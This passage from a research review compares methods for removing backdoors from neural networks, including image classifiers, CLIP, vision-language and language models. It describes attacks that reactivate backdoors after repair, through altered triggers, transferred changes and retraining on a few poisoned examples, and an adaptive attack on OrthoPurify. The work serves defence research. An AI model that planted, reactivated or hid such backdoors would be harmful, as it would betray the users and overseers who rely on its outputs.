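where S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models, and S_clean is the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. The 1 is the similarity of the backdoored model to itself.

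As an invented example, take a network with two layers.

| Layer | Clean and backdoored | Repaired and backdoored | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |

The coefficient is the average of 0.75 and 0.50, or 0.625. This means that on triggered images, the selected neurons have kept about five eighths of the extra similarity that separates a backdoored model from a clean one, not that the trigger works on 62.5% of images.

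Zhu and colleagues found high coefficients in repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. Feature Shift Tuning had a notably high coefficient, although its average ASR was 2.40%. Shared Adversarial Unlearning, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low coefficients, which the researchers attribute to training objectives that resemble adversarial training.

Feature Shift Tuning can have a high coefficient and a low ASR because it replaces the final layer. Neurons in earlier layers can still detect the trigger, and the coefficient measures their response. But the new final layer no longer turns that response into a score for the target class, so ASR, which measures the final answer, can be low. This is compatible with the method's earlier feature plots, in which triggered images still formed their own group, away from the target class.

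A high coefficient therefore suggests that the network still recognises the trigger, but not that the trigger still changes the output. Using a clean model as the baseline may also inflate the coefficient. The repaired model inherited its weights from the backdoored one, so a given neuron probably does much the same job in both, whereas the neuron in the same position in a clean model may do something unrelated. Some of the similarity between repaired and backdoored models may come from this shared origin rather than from the backdoor. An exactly purified model has the same origin, so it would be a better baseline.

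Zhu and colleagues found that, for most attacks, backdoors were easier to reactivate by altering the trigger in repaired models with higher coefficients. However, each of these correlations is based on only a few repairs.

### Altering the trigger

To test whether a variant of the trigger could still work, Zhu and colleagues searched for a small change to add to it. They used the same change on every image and limited it to 5% of the pixel value range. In the white-box test, the attacker can read the repaired model's weights but not change them. In the query-only test, the attacker sees only the model's scores and can make up to 10,000 queries per image. In the transfer test, the attacker repairs their own models, finds a change that works on them, and applies it to the target.

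The table gives average ASRs over seven attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. It includes the trigger-reconstruction method Neural Cleanse.

| Repair | Original trigger | White-box | Query-only | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% | 99.16% |
| Attention distillation | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% | 99.51% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% | 85.18% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% | Unclear |
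| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% | 80.55% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% | 70.33% |

The table omits the transfer result for FT-SAM because the paper's figures for it match the white-box figures for I-BAU on all seven attacks, which is probably a copying error. The transfer column is not directly comparable with the other two, because that test measured the size of the change differently and gave the attacker more poisoned images.

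On average, the white-box search raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 76.94 percentage points and the query-only search raised it by 42.95. The query-only search was erratic and sometimes lowered ASR. After attention distillation, its altered Blended trigger worked on only 14.14% of images, compared with 47.64% for the original trigger. For LF, its altered trigger cut ASR from 75.47% to 17.01%. Having more poisoned images improved the white-box search but not the query-only search.

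Zhu and colleagues also tested the image-and-caption model CLIP. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 training pairs, then repaired the model with plain fine-tuning or with CleanCLIP, which also trains on images and captions separately. Over four attacks, the original triggers had an average ASR of 56.84% after fine-tuning and 26.84% after CleanCLIP. White-box changes to the triggers raised these rates to 92.08% and 80.46%, and transferred changes raised them to 91.71% and 70.19%. Neither repair had fully removed the backdoors, so some of the triggers needed little change to work.

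### How clean models did in the same tests

Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can mislead ordinary classifiers too, so a high ASR for an altered trigger may not come from a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the white-box and query-only searches on clean models. The table gives the average ASRs.

| Network and dataset | Clean, white-box | Repaired, white-box | Clean, query-only | Repaired, query-only |
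|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

In the first row, the altered trigger worked on 85% of images in models that had never had a backdoor. Most of the white-box effect on this network is therefore ordinary adversarial vulnerability, and the 76.94-point rise greatly overstates how much of the backdoor remained after the repairs.

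The gap narrows further when Neural Cleanse is excluded from the average. It left the ASRs of Blended, LF, SSBA and WaNet unchanged, so those models still had working backdoors. The other five repairs average 93.2% in the white-box test and 57.6% in the query-only test, compared with 85.0% and 57.0% for clean models. The query-only test therefore shows no sign of a leftover backdoor on this network.

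Tiny ImageNet provides better evidence, since repaired models were 31 points more vulnerable than clean ones in the white-box test and 27 points in the query-only test. Unsuccessful repairs may also explain part of these gaps. I-BAU, for example, did badly on that dataset in earlier comparisons. The gaps on GTSRB and VGG19-BN are smaller, at 7 to 16 points, and unsuccessful repairs may explain part of them too.

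The 5% limit also makes the white-box test on CIFAR-10 less informative. Clean models failed so often at that limit that repaired ones could hardly do much worse. A tighter limit on the change to the trigger might have separated the two groups more clearly. Min and colleagues avoided this problem in their retraining test by using so few poisoned images that clean models mostly did not learn the backdoor.

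The comparison with clean models does not cover the transfer or CLIP results. These results show that an attacker could make the triggers work again, but without that comparison they can't show how much of the effect comes from the old backdoor.

In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues answered the objection about ordinary vulnerability by comparing the reactivated triggers with a general adversarial pattern that does not build on the original trigger. The reactivated triggers produced internal activations much like those of the original backdoor, while the general pattern did not. Starting from the original trigger also made the search for a trigger easier and faster, and the resulting triggers withstood random noise better.

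The similarity in activations is weak evidence, because a reactivated trigger is the original trigger plus a small change and would probably produce similar activations anyway. The faster search is more informative because it suggests that the original trigger still moves a repaired model's output towards the target class, even when the trigger alone no longer causes that classification.

### Imitating a retrained model

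Min and colleagues tried to produce the effect of retraining without changing the repaired model. They trained a small network to change each pixel value in an image by up to about 6% of its range, so that the repaired model would respond as its retrained version did. On CIFAR-10 models with 5% poisoning, these changes raised the ASR of triggered images by an average of 66.13 points over five repairs. The repaired models rarely gave the target label to clean images with the same kind of change.

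The paper calls this a query-based attack because, once the changes are ready, the attacker only has to send images to the repaired model. Preparing the changes takes more access, since the attacker needs a retrained version of that model to imitate. Changes prepared for one repair had an average ASR of 32.1% on models repaired in other ways.

The changes had little effect on clean models, partly because the researchers had trained for this result. Their first version also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for changes that misled an exactly purified model. The final result looks like a better answer to the adversarial objection than the one from Zhu and colleagues, but it shows only that some changes mislead repaired models and not clean ones. It does not show that repaired models are more vulnerable in general.

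This test depends on the retraining test. If retraining does not restore the backdoor, the small network has no backdoor to imitate, and the researchers excluded repairs for which this happened. The test mainly shows that someone who can't alter the deployed model might still exploit what retraining reveals.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports mixed results from another group's test, which alters each image separately. On traffic signs, the paper's pruning method kept the reactivated ASR below 50% in half of the cases and was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM. Shared Adversarial Unlearning was slightly more resistant. However, the network classified a similar share of the altered images correctly after all three repairs. Shared Adversarial Unlearning kept more of these images out of the target class, but the network gave them other wrong labels.

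### Adding noise to every input

A defender who suspects someone is searching for a working variant of the trigger could add random noise to each incoming image. Zhu and colleagues tested this with four repair methods. The table gives clean accuracy, then the ASR of the altered trigger, with the noise limit as a fraction of the pixel range.

| Repair | Noise limit 0.01 | Noise limit 0.03 | Noise limit 0.05 |
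|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Shift Tuning | 91.64% / 82.24% | 82.59% / 73.03% | 67.15% / 58.17% |
| FT-SAM | 92.13% / 90.89% | 84.84% / 86.36% | 70.12% / 74.57% |
| I-BAU | 88.85% / 77.88% | 81.32% / 75.83% | 68.09% / 72.28% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 91.31% / 71.99% | 83.33% / 67.42% | 67.95% / 56.74% |

Light noise did little to lower ASR. For FT-SAM, ASR was 87.29% without noise and 90.89% at the lowest noise level. Heavier noise lowered ASR, but between the lowest and highest levels, every model's accuracy fell more than its ASR. The altered trigger still worked on more than half of the images at every level, even when the models misclassified about a third of clean images, although the paper describes the attacks as failing under heavy noise.

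## Why backdoors return, and repairs built to prevent it

A purified model can relearn its backdoor from a handful of images, more easily than a clean model would learn it. Min and colleagues, who reported the retraining test in a 2024 paper, argue that this happens because ordinary repairs stop once the trigger fails, leaving the weights so close to the backdoored ones that slight retraining can undo the repair.

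### A straight line back to the backdoored model

To see how close the repairs had stopped, the researchers mixed each purified model with the backdoored model it came from:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

Here W₀ holds the backdoored weights and W₁ the purified ones. At t = 0.3, each weight is 70% of its backdoored value plus 30% of its purified value. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error stays low along the whole straight line between them. Unlike the curved paths of Zhao and colleagues, this line needs no training, and researchers use it to inspect a finished repair.

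Exact purification fine-tunes the model on inputs that contain the real trigger but have correct labels. When the repaired weights were mixed with the backdoored weights, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, ASR tended to exceed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half.

Min and colleagues also drew straight lines between the weights of the exactly purified model and those of the other purified models. ASR stayed low along these lines, so all the repairs had reached the same region of working weights. They conclude that exact purification moved the model deeper into this region than the other methods, which stopped near its edge.

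A defender could not detect this with clean images, because the error on them hardly changed anywhere between the backdoored and purified models.

Because t is a fraction of each line's length, the measurement doesn't show whether exact purification moved the weights further than the other repairs or in a better direction. Suppose a backdoor keeps working within 2 units of the backdoored weights in every direction. A repair that moved the weights 4 units would regain the backdoor at t = 0.5, and one that moved them 10 units would regain it at t = 0.2. But a repair that moved them 4 units would also regain it at t = 0.2 if the backdoor stopped working 0.8 units from the backdoored weights in that direction.

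### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed a repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), to push the weights further along the line. At each update, the defender takes a step from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. The objective is

minimise over W: average of L( f(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖; x), y )

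where ρ is the length of the step back. The backdoor is stronger at the point further back, so the loss on triggered images is higher there and usually gives a larger gradient. The repair starts at W₀, where the direction back is undefined, so the first update has to be an ordinary one.

The table shows one update for two invented weights, with ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Step | First weight | Second weight |
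|---|---|---|
| Backdoored weights | 5 | 1 |
| Current weights | 1 | 4 |
| Difference (length 5) | 4 | −3 |
| Point one unit back | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Gradient at the current weights | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gradient at the point one unit back | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Weights after a plain update | 0.975 | 4.025 |
| Weights after a PAM update | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The plain update leaves the distance from the backdoored weights at about 5.0, while the PAM update increases it to about 5.4. FT-SAM also calculates its gradient at a shifted point, but it shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most.

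PAM needs triggered images because the clean loss is low along the whole line, so stepping back would not raise it. To approximate these images, Min and colleagues use BTI-DBF, an inversion method that trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger. They add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels, and train on these images together with the clean set. PAM therefore requires a usable approximation of the trigger, though not the real one.

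### What PAM achieved and what it cost

The table shows PAM's average results at a 5% poisoning rate. The tests on CIFAR-10 used four attacks, and those on the other two datasets used three.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before and after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retraining | ASR after exact purification and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57% / 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
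| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14% / 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60% / 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83% / 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10% / 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

These are large improvements over the earlier repairs, most of which let the ASR return to above 70% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The weakest results were for SSBA, whose ASR returned to about 14% on both the ResNet-50 and Tiny ImageNet. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as around 2%, which fits CIFAR-10, but the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

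Reconstructing the trigger did not prevent the backdoor from returning when used alone. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, BTI-DBF reduced ASR to 2.64% or less for all four attacks, but retraining raised it again to between 68.57% and 100%. Combining the reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM's sharpness-aware training did no better, with ASRs of 92% to 100% after retraining.

The length of the step back matters a lot, as a test on the Blended attack shows.

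| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Min and colleagues suggest that a defender choose ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%, which can be done without the trigger. But in their main CIFAR-10 tests they set ρ separately for each attack, using 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and the clean-label attack. A defender couldn't do this because they wouldn't know which attack they faced.

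### Distance or direction

The results for different values of ρ are the best evidence that moving along the line makes a model more robust. As ρ rose, the purified model moved further from the backdoored one, and ASR after retraining fell. However, PAM always steps back towards the backdoored weights, so a larger ρ changes both how far the weights move and which weights move most. The poor results with sharpness-aware training suggest that the direction matters.

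Fu and Gao tested the effects of a weight change's size and direction separately in language models. They took the adapter that had partly resisted relearning because of its earlier harmless training, and randomly rotated one of its two matrices. This altered the direction of the weight change but preserved its total size and its singular values, which describe how strongly it acts along its main directions. After two epochs of retraining, ASR was 100% with the rotation and 41.7% without it.

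Their explanation is that harmless training happened to move the weights against the direction that poisoned training would take. The harmlessly trained adapter therefore had a high loss on the poisoned examples in the first epoch, 3.020 compared with 2.270 for a fresh adapter. A random rotation removes this opposition on average. The experiment tested resistance gained from harmless training, not from a repair, but it rules out the idea that a large weight change is protective whatever its direction.

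In the repaired adapters, the attack success rate (ASR) after one epoch of retraining depended on how much of the adapter's response to the trigger remained (rank correlation 0.986), not on the overall size of the weight change. Repeated removal cut this response to about 12% of its original energy and lowered the one-epoch ASR to zero. After two epochs, however, ASR reached 100%, the same as for a clean base model. Removing a backdoor can at best make relearning as slow as it is for a clean model, so any further resistance has to come from something the defender adds.

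Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a language model, supports the same conclusion. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that robust unlearning should concentrate its changes in the weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and avoid those that matter for everything else, rather than just move the model far from the original.

Distance along Min and colleagues' line is therefore probably more a sign of robustness than a cause of it. Exact purification trains on the real trigger, so it can change the weights the trigger uses, and the resulting model looks distant when the backdoor is measured along the line.

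### Repair as deliberate forgetting

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues tried to work out which direction a repair should take. They started from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task as it learns a new one. Most researchers try to prevent this, but a defender wants the network to forget the backdoor.

They treat the model's history as three tasks in sequence: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the repair. Let θ_c, θ_b and θ_u be the weights after each. The repair is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as the clean one on both clean and triggered images. To turn this into a condition on the weights, they approximate the network as linear in its weights:

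f_after(x) ≈ f_before(x) + ∇f(x) · (θ_after − θ_before)

For a triggered image, the repair has to cancel the change that the backdoor made:

∇f(x) · (θ_u − θ_b) = −∇f(x) · (θ_b − θ_c)

For a clean image, the backdoor changed nothing, so the repair should change nothing either:

∇f(x) · (θ_u − θ_b) = 0

The repair should therefore move the weights in the opposite direction to the backdoor and at right angles to the ordinary task. The right angle matters because the defender has neither the clean weights nor the trigger and can only estimate the backdoor's direction. When the backdoor and the ordinary task overlap, an error in this estimate also harms performance on the ordinary task. If the defender could reverse the backdoor's movement exactly, the result would be the clean model, and the angle would not matter.

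The analysis assumes that the order of the first two tasks makes no difference, since real attackers usually train on both together. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training one ResNet-18 on clean data and then BadNets data, and another in the reverse order. Both ended with about the same accuracy and ASR as a network trained on all the data at once. However, each stage included a few examples from the other task, and BadNets is among the easiest backdoors to separate from the ordinary task. The test therefore supports the assumption only for a favourable case.

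### How BI-BAU works

Their method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), is a form of adversarial unlearning like I-BAU, but it searches for altered images that resemble triggered ones more closely. A triggered image makes the backdoored model choose the target class, while a clean model would still recognise what the image shows. The defender has no clean model, so the model under repair takes its place. The defender alternates between two steps:

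1. The defender alters each clean image, by at most 25 of the 255 pixel levels, so that the original backdoored model misclassifies it but the model under repair still recognises it. The search also favours changes that shift the image's features in the estimated direction of the backdoor.
2. The defender trains the model under repair to give the altered images their correct labels, while also training on the clean images. Two penalties control which weights move.

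If d is the difference between the backdoored and current weights, the penalties are

dᵀ F_clean d and 1 / (1 + dᵀ F_altered d)

F_clean and F_altered measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, on clean and altered images respectively. The first penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. The second shrinks as the weights that matter for altered images move away from their backdoored values.

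Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 0.1 for clean images and 3 for altered ones, and another weight has these values reversed. Moving the first weight by 1 gives penalties of 0.1 and 1/4, a total of 0.35. Moving the second by 1 gives 3 and 1/1.1, a total of about 3.91. The moves are the same size, but the objective penalises the first far less.

Zhu and colleagues tested each part's contribution on four CIFAR-10 attacks. With adversarial training alone, the average ASR after retraining was 65.67%. Adding only the parts that push against the backdoor, one in each step, reduced this to 6.82% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.12% to 80.82%. Also adding the parts that protect the ordinary task gave an ASR of 5.50% and a clean accuracy of 84.16%. This is good evidence that direction matters, although the test does not separate the effect of the feature term in the first step from that of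 the weight penalty in the second.

### How both repairs did after reactivation

The same paper gives what appears to be the only independent test of PAM. The table shows ASR after retraining for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the version of BI-BAU that doesn't need to know the target class. Narcissus had a poisoning rate of only 0.05%. The two adaptive attacks leave the correct labels on some triggered training images, which makes clean and backdoor features harder to separate.

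| Attack | Exact purification | PAM | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 58.10% | 3.60% |
| Blended | 0.00% | 20.00% | 4.30% |
| WaNet | 0.10% | 19.40% | 12.80% |
| Input-Aware | 0.80% | 9.60% | 7.00% |
| SSBA | 26.10% | 1.90% | 7.00% |
| Refool | 70.80% | 82.50% | 11.60% |
| SIG | 0.00% | 69.62% | 33.77% |
| Narcissus | 2.60% | 72.66% | 20.92% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.00% | 72.50% | 4.90% |
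| Adaptive-Patch | 0.00% | 45.60% | 19.00% |
| Average | 10.04% | 45.18% | 12.48% |

Zhu and colleagues find PAM unreliable against Refool, SIG and Narcissus, whose backdoors overlap more with the ordinary task. They attribute this to BTI-DBF's difficulty reconstructing such triggers. That explanation fits SIG, where BTI-DBF alone left an ASR of 83.26% before retraining. It fits Narcissus less well, since BTI-DBF had reduced that backdoor's ASR to 1.44%.

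Refool is weaker evidence against PAM than SIG or Narcissus. Exact purification trains on the real trigger, yet its attack success rate (ASR) still rose back to 70.80% on Refool, while it stayed below 3% on the other two. A high ASR on Refool may therefore be due more to how easily the network learns a reflection than to what the repair left behind.

The most surprising result is for BadNets. The paper lists it among the attacks that PAM resists well, but reports a figure of 58.10%, compared with 3.90% in Min and colleagues' test. Both groups retrained on five poisoned BadNets images. Min and colleagues used 1,000 images in total, while Zhu and colleagues report adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training data, which would be only ten. If that percentage is not a misprint for 2%, a third of Zhu and colleagues' images were poisoned, which made their test much harsher.

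On other datasets, PAM and BI-BAU both failed seriously against some attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, average ASR after retraining was 64.61% for PAM and 31.91% for BI-BAU. BI-BAU's ASR returned to 96.72% on SIG and 66.68% on Narcissus. A version of BI-BAU that is given the target class averaged 13.53%, but its ASR still returned to 65.90% on SIG. On German traffic signs, PAM's ASR stayed at or near zero for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA, but reached 91.29% for Refool and 78.81% for Input-Aware.

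BI-BAU also did well in Min and colleagues' query-based test. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 5.75%, compared with 30.72% for PAM.

Both repairs reduced accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 90.32% to 84.18% after BI-BAU and 83.14% after PAM. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 47.82% to between 36% and 37% after either. Zhu and colleagues also built stronger versions of the two adaptive attacks, which train the model to give triggered images features close to those of the target class. Against these, BI-BAU kept average ASR after retraining to 7.70%, but accuracy fell by 17.61 points.

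BI-BAU does not need a reconstructed trigger, but its settings depended on the attack. Zhu and colleagues used one value for most attacks when setting the balance between clean and backdoor features. They used a lower value for Refool and a still lower one for SIG, Narcissus and the adaptive attacks. They also changed the learning rate and the weight of the penalty that protects the ordinary task. A defender who used the settings for most attacks on a SIG backdoor could get a worse result than the table shows.

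A model can respond to the trigger much as a clean one does and still relearn the backdoor quickly. For WaNet, Zhu and colleagues calculated a rescaled backdoor existence coefficient of 0.1765 after Shared Adversarial Unlearning and 0.1764 after BI-BAU. Retraining brought the first model's ASR back to 96.10% but the second's only to 12.80%, a difference that comparing activations would not have predicted.

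No independent test of BI-BAU has appeared yet. The retraining tests also use fixed settings, such as Min and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could try others. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested on language models prevented relearning once its researchers had tried enough learning rates. They retrained on about 1,000 questions, far more than a few poisoned images, so the result does not show that PAM or BI-BAU would fail. But a low ASR after retraining at one learning rate may not hold at another.

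## Repairs on language, vision-language and retrieval models

Researchers developed most of these repairs on small image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Many newer models write text, rank documents or produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image or text. These models often have no target class, so researchers need other ways to tell whether a trigger works.

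| Model | Ordinary output | Example of a backdoor | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-and-caption model | Embeddings | Moves triggered images close to a chosen caption | Share of triggered images matched to that caption |
| Vision-language model | Text about an image | Inserts a chosen phrase | Share of answers containing the phrase |
| Language model | Text | Switches to another language or tone | Share of texts that a second program classifies that way |
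| Retriever | Ranked documents | Ranks irrelevant documents first | Quality of the answers based on those documents |

As with image classifiers, a model without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero. A language model, for example, sometimes writes cheerful text without any trigger.

Language and vision-language models usually start from a public pre-trained network, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier often starts from random weights. If the public weights are clean, the defender can subtract them from the suspect weights to see everything that fine-tuning changed.

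### CleanCLIP

CLIP contains one network that turns images into embeddings and another that does the same for captions. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from the others. For image i in a batch, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ over j of exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a constant that controls how much close competitors matter. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images. To classify a photo, the user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

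An attacker can plant a backdoor by pairing images that contain the trigger with captions about a chosen subject, such as bananas. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on clean pairs with the usual loss, and also applies the loss to images and captions separately. In the image version, s_ij compares image i with an altered copy of image j, which may be cropped or recoloured. The text version compares captions with reworded copies.

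The extra terms encourage the image network to group images by what they show, without relying on the captions it has learned to associate with them. They probably also move the weights further, because a model that already matches clean pairs well has little to learn from more of them but may not have learned to match altered copies. Like plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP disrupts the backdoor only as a side effect. It left a lower ASR than plain fine-tuning in the CLIP tests by Zhu and colleagues, but altered triggers restored much of the backdoor's effect.

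### Removing directions from a weight change

OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, uses the public weights more directly. A large vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter connecting them. People often fine-tune only the adapter, so the attacker in the main experiments changes only that part.

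For each weight matrix in the adapter, the defender takes these steps:

1. The defender subtracts the pre-trained weights from the suspect ones to get the change ΔW, then uses singular value decomposition to find the ten input directions to which ΔW responds most strongly.
2. The defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pre-trained adapter on 64 clean examples for eight steps and finds the ten strongest directions of that change.
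3. The defender compares the two sets using principal angles. An angle of 0° means that both sets contain the direction, and 90° means that the clean set contains nothing like it. Any direction above 50° counts as hijacked.
4. The defender removes the hijacked directions, collected in a matrix D, from the suspect weights:

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

An invented example with three input directions, keeping the two strongest from each model, shows the effect.

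| Input direction | Strength in suspect model | Strength in clean reference | Strength after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Both models use the first direction, so its angle is 0° and the repair keeps it. The repair removes the third direction, whose angle is 90° because only the suspect model uses it. If only triggered images have a component in that direction, the fine-tuned change no longer responds to the trigger.

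The paper calls this pattern direction hijacking because the backdoor seems to take over a few directions that clean fine-tuning would have used for the ordinary task. The overall strengths of the directions were nearly the same with and without a backdoor. The clean reference does not need to be a good model, because its main directions settle early and further training mostly makes the change larger. The hijacked directions found using a clean reference trained for two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained one.

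Removing directions other than those OrthoPurify selected worked much less well. For BadNets, OrthoPurify removed three directions that held 3.4% of the weight change's energy (the sum of its squared entries), and ASR fell to zero. Removing three random directions from the top ten left an average ASR of 70.7%. Removing the three that best matched the clean reference took out 15.4% of the energy but left an ASR of 83.79%.

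### OrthoPurify compared with pruning

The main experiments used two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and six attacks that made the model output a fixed phrase. The table gives the average ASR over the six attacks.

| Repair | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
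| Fine-pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | 32.0% | 49.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-pruning was as inconsistent as it had been on image classifiers. On LLaVA captions, it left an ASR of 0.59% for BadNets and 86.91% for Blended. Plain fine-tuning lowered ASR on Qwen's question answering but often ruined the model. Against Blended, ASR fell to 0.20%, while the score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

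The paper adapted the three pruning methods from convolutional classifiers, and how it adapted them may have made them less effective. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left all six attack success rates on Qwen captions unchanged to two decimal places, so it may not have found the relevant neurons. Channel-Lipschitz pruning did poorly even though the paper set its threshold at one standard deviation above the mean, which prunes far more than the original method's three to five standard deviations.

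OrthoPurify's effect on ordinary performance varied. It raised LLaVA's average caption score but lowered the question-answering score of the model with the VLOOD backdoor from 70.18 to 61.39. It also lowered a clean LLaVA model's question-answering score from 71.03 to 66.93, although the paper recommends the repair as a precaution for models that may be clean.

The number of directions compared matters most. Several attacks kept a high ASR with three directions, but ten were enough to lower it for all attacks. The paper advises defenders to use the largest number that does not harm ordinary performance, which they can choose without the trigger. Eight clean examples were enough to bring ASR to zero. Using examples from a different photo collection also removed the BadNets backdoor but lowered the caption score from 121.48 to 111.80.

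Beyond adapters, OrthoPurify also reduced ASR to zero when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion weights of LLaVA, and when the researchers applied it to a CLIP image classifier. But in every test, the researchers assumed that the defender had clean pre-trained weights. A backdoor already present in those weights would not appear in ΔW, and a classifier trained from scratch has no pre-trained weights to subtract.

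### An adaptive attack and re-poisoning

An attacker who knows OrthoPurify can penalise weight changes outside the directions that clean fine-tuning uses. At moderate penalty strengths, the BadNets backdoor still had an ASR above 91% after repair with the usual 50° threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced ASR to zero in every case. A stronger penalty stopped the attacker from planting a working backdoor.

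The paper suggests lowering the threshold if the defender suspects such an attack. A defender has no obvious way to tell, so 20° may be the better default. Against the ordinary BadNets attack, the 20° threshold left the caption score at 112.2, compared with 112.7 before the repair and 105.8 at 50°.

The researchers fine-tuned repaired LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples to test whether the backdoor would return. Models repaired with fine-pruning or channel-Lipschitz pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples. ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify.

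Fine-pruning is the more informative comparison because it had cut ASR to 0.59% for BadNets and 3.71% for TrojVLM, the two attacks in this test, before the backdoors returned. Channel-Lipschitz pruning had left ASRs above 50% for both, so those models had less to relearn. The weights are consistent with this result, since the earlier repairs kept at least 93% of the energy in the hijacked directions and OrthoPurify kept at most 17%. The test did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it does not show whether relearning is as slow after OrthoPurify as it would be in a clean model.

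### Planting a backdoor in order to remove another

ProtoPurify, the method in *Plato's Form* (2026), looks for changes that resemble known backdoors, whereas OrthoPurify looks for directions that clean fine-tuning lacks. ProtoPurify builds prototypes from pairs of clean and backdoored language models, uses them to find the affected layers of a suspect model, and suppresses the parts of the weights that align with the prototypes. On two language models, the paper reports a better balance between removing backdoors and preserving ordinary performance than six other defences. The method works only if the unknown backdoor resembles the known ones.

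In a newer kind of fine-tuning repair, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this gives the defender triggered examples to train on. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models and reports that it works across different types of backdoor.

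Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how removing one backdoor affects others. They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two put it in upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"). Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

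To remove one backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into ordinary text and kept the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. Only 1% of the training texts contained the trigger, or about 205 of the 20,480 used over 20 training steps. Training on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

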